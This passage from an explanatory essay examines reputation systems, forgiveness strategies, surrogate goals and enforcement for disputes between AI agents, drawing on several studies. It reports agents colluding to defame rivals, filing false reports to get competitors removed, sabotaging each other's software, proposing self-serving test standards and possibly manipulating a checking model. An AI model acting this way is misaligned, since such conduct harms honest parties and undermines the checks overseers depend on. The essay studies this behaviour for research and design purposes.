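Airbnb later tested blind reviews on a working marketplace. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains that the company had been publishing each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyzes a 2014 experiment in which some users instead saw reviews only after both parties had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparisons between marketplaces.

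In another article, *Tit for Tat?*, two of the researchers, Holtz and Fradkin (2020), report that guests gave 31 percent fewer one-star ratings and hosts gave 11 percent fewer. The share of reviews containing negative text rose by 12 percent for guests and 17 percent for hosts, and three-star ratings became more common. One would expect these changes if people were retaliating less and complaining more honestly. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 percent, about a hundredth of a star, so an operator watching the average would have missed most of the change.

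Guests and hosts also wrote more reviews, apparently because they were curious about what the other had written. In the laboratory, blind ratings had reduced participation. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of curiosity, so participation might also fall in a marketplace for agents, unless the operator required a rating after each transaction.

Although reviews became more honest, Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, in which customers choose bad listings because they cannot tell them from good ones. Fradkin writes in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the team could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. Blind reviews can still be worth adopting to reduce retaliation, but an operator shouldn't assume they will also help buyers find reliable sellers.

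Blind reviews work best between parties who will not meet again. An Airbnb guest can rarely punish a host after the reviews appear, but the coffee distributor's agent could read the café agent's rating after two weeks and cancel the next order. The delay also leaves other buyers without a warning for two weeks. That may be acceptable for holiday rentals, but an agent that completes hundreds of transactions a day could cheat many customers before the first complaint appeared.

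### Tests with language-model agents

Tests of reputation systems for AI agents have mainly measured cooperation. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet and tested it on societies of 20 GPT-4o Mini agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving program and an investment game. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to deal with it again. Agents could also gossip about others.

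| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The percentages are cooperation rates in the last five rounds. Almost all the benefit remained when agents relied only on their own experience, which suggests that a small group can cooperate without much of the audience that makes a reputation for resolve valuable. In a large market, however, an agent often deals with strangers, with whom it has no experience.

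RepuNet's agents mostly cut ties with partners that exploited them, and about 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving program was positive. No agent had to harm itself to punish another, and leaving a bad partner was easy. Some of the agents also began with instructions to value the common good. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence of cooperation, but it provides little evidence about agents that cannot easily leave, such as one whose supplier is holding its money.

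In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested gossip among agents that were all instructed to pursue their own interests. In their main game, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another, and no pair meets twice. Under their system, ALIGN, the recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, six of eight models never cooperated, and the other two cooperated 8 and 36 percent of the time. With gossip, cooperation rates ranged from 60 to 100 percent.

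The agents gradually stopped helping a member that always defected. Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders that praised each other and falsely accused every other agent. With most models, honest agents still earned more than the colluders because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But the researchers warn that such a system could spread defamation if operators deployed it without safeguards.

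When the researchers replaced the messages with a simple 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply. It partly recovered when they told the agents which number was good, but several models still did worse than with messages. A standing rule requires the reason an agent refused to help, which a message can explain but a single number cannot. ALIGN's design also avoids eBay's problem, because in the main game only the recipient reports and the two agents never meet again, so the donor has little opportunity to retaliate against an unfavorable message.

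The results in *CoopEval* are less encouraging. The benchmark tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four social dilemmas with different aids to cooperation. It scaled the average payoff so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| One game, no history | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, with their recent actions | 0.32 |
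| New partners, with their recent actions and those of their earlier partners | 0.23 |

Reputation supported cooperation less well than repeated play. The richer history contains the information that a standing rule needs, but it did not help. The margins of error are too wide to show whether it did harm. In a separate test on the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could see reputations also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. The researchers suspect that models handle long histories poorly.

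When paired with a new partner, agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time if that partner had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. These rates do not separate partners that had exploited someone from partners that had punished a cheat, so it is unclear whether the agents would excuse justified punishment. Comparing the two would be simple and valuable. If agents treat every defection alike, giving them more history will not make them judge partners by standing, and the operator would have to calculate each agent's standing and publish it.

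*CoopEval* differed from the other two studies in ways that probably made cooperation harder. It mixed strong and weak models, and the record it gave agents listed actions but not anyone's judgment of them. Unlike RepuNet, it did not let agents choose their partners. An open marketplace will also mix strong and weak models, but its agents can usually choose their partners.

### Does an agent have a stable identity?

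All these systems assume that the agent with a record is the same agent that earned it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this assumption does not hold for language-model agents. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping the same name. A company could build a good record with a careful agent and then switch to a reckless one. It could also abandon a bad record by registering again. Someone could also copy a trusted agent and alter the copy.

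They also argue that a bad reputation cannot discipline an agent the way it disciplines a person. The model's parameters stay fixed while it works, and an operator can delete its memory, so punishment may have no lasting effect. In their view, RepuNet succeeded because its designers kept identities and settings stable and excluded manipulation, conditions that would not hold in an open network.

One reply is that companies also change their staff and still have reputations. Hu and colleagues respond that a company has people behind it who lose money when its reputation falls. But so does the café agent, whose owner chooses its model and instructions and loses business if suppliers avoid it. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for now, but expect it to fail as agents hire other agents and some operate without an identifiable owner. That is a serious problem for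 anonymous registries but a smaller one for marketplaces that admit only known companies.

Another reply is that an operator could require a large deposit for each new identity. The researchers concede that this could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard it as economic regulation rather than reputation. The deposit would also exclude small companies that cannot afford it.

ALIGN provides some evidence against the claim that agents are insensitive to reputation. Several models defected without gossip and cooperated when others could hear about their conduct, although their parameters never changed. Reputation can apparently affect an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't suffer from a bad one, provided that its instructions and memory let it anticipate the consequences. An operator could still remove that memory, so the objection remains strong where nobody checks how an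 agent is configured.

Unstable identity also weakens a reputation for resolve, but an owner could exploit the uncertainty by letting an aggressive agent win a few public disputes and then replacing it with a milder one under the same name. The milder agent would inherit the deterrent effect without having to fight.

Hu and colleagues propose tying each identity to the agent's exact configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They admit it is unclear how large a change must be to count. If every small edit counts, an agent can escape a bad record by changing one word of its instructions, and honest agents will lose good records whenever their owners update them. Frequent resets could also encourage retaliation, because after each one an established agent would have the same reason to show toughness early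 that Dafoe's new leaders have.

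## Forgiveness, surrogate goals and outside enforcement

A marketplace's rules apply only to disputes that take place on it. An agent's owner can also address disputes elsewhere by changing how the agent responds to an injury, what it treats as an injury, or who settles the dispute. Each change interrupts the sequence from injury to reprisal at a different point, and each has a drawback.

### How one mistake starts a feud

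A mistake by one agent can start a feud between two, even if neither is hostile and there is no audience. Suppose both play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns T = 5 and the other earns S = 0. In the table, player A defects by accident in round 2, perhaps because a payment fails to go through. The last column shows players that follow a contrite version of tit-for-tat, explained below.

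| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two contrite players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 2 | A defects by mistake | A defects by mistake |
| 3 | B retaliates, A cooperates | B retaliates, A cooperates |
| 4 | A retaliates, B cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 5 | B retaliates, A cooperates | Both cooperate |

The tit-for-tat players now take turns retaliating. Each alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round, until another mistake changes the pattern. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperating. If the other player defects by mistake, both keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake. These two mistakes are equally likely, so alternating retaliation leads to mutual cooperation as often as to mutual defection. Any mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation again.

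Over a long game, the players therefore spend half their time taking turns defecting, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin. Rarer mistakes lengthen each phase but don't change the average if the game lasts long enough.

*Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) cites a 1992 result by Nowak and Sigmund that tit-for-tat does not win in the end when players make random errors. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) reports that accidental errors also reduced cooperation among people whose partner strictly returned every move, and recommends generosity as the remedy.

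### How much to forgive

A generous version of tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but forgives a defection with probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too high, a partner may start defecting on purpose. Because the generous player responds only to its partner's last move, the partner has just two ways to exploit it over a long game.

The partner could defect in every other round. Each defection gains it T − R = 2. In the next round it cooperates, and with probability 1 − q it faces retaliation and loses R − S = 3. The partner gains nothing overall from this pattern if 2 ≤ 3 × (1 − q), which means q must be at most 1/3.

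The partner could also defect in every round. It would then earn 5 whenever the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 it would earn by cooperating as long as q is at most 1/2. The highest safe rate of forgiveness has to satisfy both conditions:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With these payoffs, q is 1/3, so each defection provokes a reprisal two times in three and a mistake leads to two reprisals on average. If each player makes a mistake in 1 percent of rounds, their average payoff is about 2.97, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simpler game, where a player gives up c to help and the partner gains b, both parts of the formula reduce to 1 − c/b, which matches the condition under which cooperation was worthwhile for their learning agents.

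The formula assumes patient players. If the partner has a discount factor of d = 0.9, the highest safe forgiveness rate falls to about 0.26, and at d = 2/3 it is zero. An agent dealing with a supplier that may soon leave the market can therefore safely forgive only rarely.

Fixed rules for forgiving are easier to exploit than random ones. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner that defects every other round earns an average of 4 points per round and leaves it with 1.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes random forgiveness as a way around this problem. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that forgiveness is essential when players make errors, but that others exploit it when cooperation is worth too little, and that it fails in a population dominated by exploiters.

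An agent that forgives does not retaliate for every injury. Theory and simulations provide strong evidence that this works between two players, but the formula does not account for observers. In the chain-store model, every later challenger learns from a single concession that the chain is ordinary, so forgiving a third of all injuries would destroy its reputation almost at once. Observers who judge an agent by its average conduct, like those in Berger and De Silva's model, would be more tolerant of forgiveness.

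Forgiveness works well for accidents but poorly for deliberate tests of an agent's resolve, and an agent that forgives at random treats the two alike. In the coffee dispute, suppose the café agent announces that it will accept the $250 credit for each supplier's first late delivery of the year. If all thirty of its other suppliers take advantage of this, the agent suffers the same losses it had refused the credit to avoid.

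### Accepting a deserved reprisal

In 1989, the anthropologist Robert Boyd described a more discriminating rule called contrite tit-for-tat. Under its standing rule, a justified reprisal does not cost a player its good standing. Both players begin in good standing, and each retaliates only if it is in good standing and its partner is not. In the table, A loses its standing by defecting in round 2 and regains it by cooperating in round 3 while B retaliates. B's reprisal was justified, so A does not retaliate, and the quarrel ends after one reprisal instead of an average of two.

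Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and a strategy called Pavlov, which changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even faster against players that had. The difference matters in a marketplace where agents run on many models and some have never learned to allow for errors.

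Contrition works when an agent makes a mistake and knows it. If A wrongly believes that B has defected, both consider their own reprisals justified and take turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do. An agreed record of deliveries and payments would prevent many of these errors, as it would under other standing rules.

Unlike forgiveness, contrition lets the victim retaliate, and the offender then accepts the punishment without striking back. This preserves deterrence, and the offender loses only one round's payoff. But an agent protecting a reputation for resolve may be unwilling to accept even a deserved punishment in public. Some of the Claude agents that had sabotaged one another's software apologized and reversed the damage, which suggests that language models can be contrite, though those agents had no lasting reputation at stake.

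### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal makes threats and reprisals less destructive but does not eliminate them. Baumann explains the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* and credits the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld with suggesting it in a conversation. Baumann also cites a post in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces the same idea but argues that it would fail. In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her values so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he produces only a useless ball of metal.

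*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed his agent to treat the burning of $100 as equally bad, so Alice can threaten to burn the money instead.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and that carrying out either threat would cost Alice $100. Suppose also that Bob's agent gives in 70 percent of the time and that Alice carries out half of the threats it refuses. If she threatens to advertise, Bob loses 0.7 × $300 + 0.15 × $1,000 = $360 on average. If she threatens to burn money, he loses only 0.7 × $300 = $210. Alice gains 0.7 × $300 − 0.15 × $100 = $195 on average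 in both cases, so she has no reason to object.

Baumann sets out several requirements for a surrogate goal. It should not affect the agent's behavior when nobody is threatening the agent. It should be separate from the agent's real goals, or a single act could harm both. Others must believe that the agent cares about it. It should also make threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. If threats become less attractive, a threatener may punish the agent for adopting the goal, and if they become more attractive, the agent will receive more of them.

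### Why both sides might agree

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a general theory of such arrangements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off, however the representatives would have handled the original dispute. The parties don't have to agree on a fair settlement or predict who would have won.

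The main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert with oil. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a war and each gets −3. If one sends an army and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. A country could also send only its leader to claim the desert, but this is normally foolish because a rival with an army would invade.

Both countries can do better by instructing their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then face a decision with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. When the demands conflict, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each side claims the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one of every sixteen disputes on average. The instructions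 therefore raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The argument assumes that representatives ignore options that are always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also be sure that the other follows the arrangement, since a country that secretly sent an army would gain 5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that the other side can check afterward, such as a promise not to use certain weapons.

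*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that payments can make such agreements possible in more disputes. In its version of the game of chicken, the worst outcome improves from −9 to −2 for each player, and no outcome becomes worse for either. In tests on randomly generated games, payments substantially increased the number and size of the available improvements.

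*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) analyzes another approach, in which agents renegotiate after bargaining fails. Each agent makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands conflict, each agent proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. For example, the coffee companies' agents could still fail to agree about the $150 but continue trading while the marketplace held the money.

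Agents may have reasons to refuse such arrangements. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns that an agent may bargain more aggressively once it knows that a failed negotiation will do little harm. Other agents would anticipate this and decline to take part. They might also insist on different arrangements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. As a safeguard, the group proposes that an agent make the same demands whether or not the other side participates.

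### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

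The simplest method was a prompt that explained the goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, which taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it usually would to the matching ordinary threats. The third split the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth added special training for the translation step.

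The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model should behave the same way in these scenarios as it did before.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
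| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three separate requests | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The points are approximate changes in the percentage chance of acting to save the money. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-request method because it combines a good match with the fewest side effects. It also had little or no effect on general ability, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. With GPT-3.5, the three-request method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused to translate so many of the threats.

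In early trials, even strong models often gave in to threats, and they gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. Other models never gave in. The researchers had to correct both problems with longer instructions before adding any surrogate goal, so the results show what models can do with careful guidance. The models tested are now several generations old.

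The experiment also had no agent choosing which threat to make, so it shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless target. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains why threateners are hard to convince. Observers usually learn what an agent values by watching how it spends money, but a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect ordinary spending. Developers could get around this by letting others inspect the agent's goals directly.

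Threateners also know things that the target doesn't, including how much they would lose by carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) works through a case in which these losses vary randomly. If the harmful and harmless threats are equally attractive on average, the threatener chooses the harmless one only half the time. Reducing the threatener's loss from the harmless threat by two standard deviations raises this to 92 percent. But by Baumann's formulas, it also makes the target's expected loss of bargaining power about 3.6 times as large.

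### When the thing at stake is standing

In Baumann's model, as in the chain-store game, reputation can make a threat believable because the threatener may gain by carrying it out, even at an immediate loss. A target facing a demand for $150 and a threatened loss of $900 should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat will be carried out is more than one in six.

A surrogate goal can still work against a threatener that wants a reputation for resolve, because burning $100 in public shows that the threatener will accept a loss to keep its word. But this is enough only if observers are impressed by the sacrifice, since a threatener that has to impress them with the damage it can do has a reason to attack the real target instead.

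The defender's position is more difficult. The café agent resists because thirty suppliers will see it give in, even if the threat is to burn money. A surrogate goal is designed not to change how often the agent gives in, so it doesn't reduce the pressure to resist. The agent also can't simply choose a harmless substitute for its reputation, because its reputation consists of what others believe about it.

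A surrogate goal could even start a feud. An agent that defends the goal as it defends its real ones may respond to a harmless attack on it with a harmful act, such as withholding $900. Baumann tentatively suggests that people's anger at the burning of flags or holy books might be a human surrogate goal. If so, the precedent is discouraging, because people have killed one another over flag burning, which itself does little damage. To prevent such feuds, both sides would need surrogate goals, so that retaliation also had a harmless target.

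The theory also helps less if agents care only about their rank. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that two parties can almost always find a safe improvement if they can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how their dispute ends. The main exception is a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Medieval Icelanders thought of honor in roughly this way. Two agents competing for first place in a ranking would have nothing to gain jointly except the money they saved by not fighting.

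Simulated conflict seems more promising for disputes about standing. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that agents agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. It cites single combat and "counting coup" as human precedents. In counting coup, Native American warriors of the Plains won honor by touching an enemy in battle. Both practices let people win a reputation with less bloodshed, but observers respected the winners because the danger was real. A contest in which an agent risks nothing would show little about its resolve, so the loser might have to give something up.

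Agents may have less reason to resist these arrangements than ordinary threats. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a player may want a reputation for resisting coercion, but expect that it would usually benefit from a reputation for going along with safe improvements. This seems right where observers understand the arrangement, but observers who don't may see any cooperation as surrender.

### Enforcement that rivals can abuse

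An agent has less need to frighten others, or to retaliate when harmed, if someone else punishes those who harm it. Police did this in Nowak and colleagues' simulation, and honor strategies nearly disappeared once the police were reliable. However, outside enforcement also gives agents a new way to attack each other.

Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulated settings. Agents competed to promote products on social media, to provide the most popular chatbot, or to catch fish from a shared lake. They had rules to follow and could report one another for breaking them. Half the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers created some of the bad agents by training a model on faulty medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings, and others by giving them aggressive instructions.

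Under the simplest system, a single report removed its target from the competition. The specially trained bad agents used false reports to eliminate rivals, although nobody had taught or told them to. In the social media and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, most of the trained bad agents' reports were accurate, probably because rivals that overfished reduced their catch. But agents with aggressive instructions filed so many false reports that the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

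Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simple system with four others. The scores in the table are for the specially trained bad agents. A score of 1 means a system was no better than chance at removing bad agents while sparing good ones, and higher scores are better.

| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone an agent reports | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small model check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
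| Also remove agents that file false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give reports more weight if the reporter has been reliable | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Also increase the penalty for each further false report | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters sometimes worked extremely well, especially when agents had instructions to abuse the system. But it punished an honest mistake as severely as a campaign of lies, which explains its score of 0.72. The last system was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. It calculates each reporter's reliability as:

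reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + ... + f))

Here v is the number of reports that the checker accepted, f is the number it rejected, and k sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent has a reliability of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If k is 3, the reliability of an agent with no accepted reports falls to 1/3 after one false report and to about 0.1 after three. It would then take seven reports at that reliability to trigger a check. With a fixed penalty, an agent could protect its reliability by mixing true reports with false ones, but the growing penalty eventually defeats this strategy.

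The system never removes an agent for filing a false report. It only disregards the agent's reports, so an agent that makes an occasional mistake loses some influence but can stay in the market. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also required less checking than the system that examined every report. One weakness is that a bad reporter could return to 2/3 by registering under a new name.

These results concern false reports made for competitive advantage, not revenge. The main reason to expect enforcement to prevent feuds is that agents may retaliate less when they can report an offense, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test this. An accurate report can also be an act of revenge, and their system would reward it. That may be acceptable, since a true complaint is usually less harmful than a cancelled order, but permanent removal is a severe penalty for a small offense. A feuding agent that could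 have its rival expelled would have a strong reason to search the rival's record for violations.

### Compensation, referral, arbitration and delay

Compensation repairs the injury, so the victim has less reason to retaliate. Feuding clans used it widely, and in Chen's experiments with language models, returning lost points partly restored a victim's attachment to its group. Those experiments measured generosity rather than retaliation, so they are only indirect evidence that compensation prevents retaliation.

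The coffee companies could set the compensation in advance. If their contract charged the distributor $200 for each day of delay, the café agent would automatically receive $400 for the late shipment, and neither agent would have to make a concession that the other suppliers could see. But if the charge were too low, the distributor could treat payment as permission to deliver late, and if it were too high, the cafés would profit from late deliveries and might try to cause them.

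When an agent refers a dispute to a human, the human decides whether to retaliate. Claude agents in Anthropic's software experiment sometimes asked a person to step in as part of a truce, which shows that agents will use this option without being told to. It does not show that referral caused the truce, because the agents had already stopped fighting. A proper test would give half the agents the option at the start.

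An owner could require its agent to refer a dispute for approval whenever a response would cost more than the injury. The café agent would then need approval before giving up $900 of trade over $150. If each review cost $20, the rule would break even if it prevented one such dispute in every 45 cases. A mandatory rule might also protect the agent's standing. Others may see a voluntary request for help as weakness, but they learn nothing about an agent's resolve from a request it had to make. The Venetian governor's order to make peace may have helped the Paštrovići in the same way.

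Arbitration goes further, because an outsider decides the dispute for both sides. The evidence for it comes mainly from human precedents, though tests on AI agents may exist outside the research on reputation. Precedents such as medieval Iceland's courts suggest that a decision needs some means of enforcement. A marketplace could enforce decisions by holding the disputed money until the arbitrator decides who gets it.

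A language model would be a cheap arbitrator, but the parties might learn to manipulate it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could attack their checking model directly, but they did not test this. Parties can also manipulate the choice of standard, as when a Claude agent proposed performance tests that favored its own program. The marketplace should therefore choose the arbitrator and the standard before a dispute begins.

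Cooling-off periods also rely on human precedent. Montenegrin clans stayed indoors after a killing and later agreed to truces, which gave mediators time to work. The delay also gave people time to calm down, which a software agent may not need. Two tit-for-tat agents that waited a day before each reprisal would still retaliate forever, only more slowly. A delay helps them only if something changes before it ends, such as when the missing payment arrives or a person reads the file. The victim remains exposed during the delay, so the marketplace might have to stop the offender from taking new orders until it ends.
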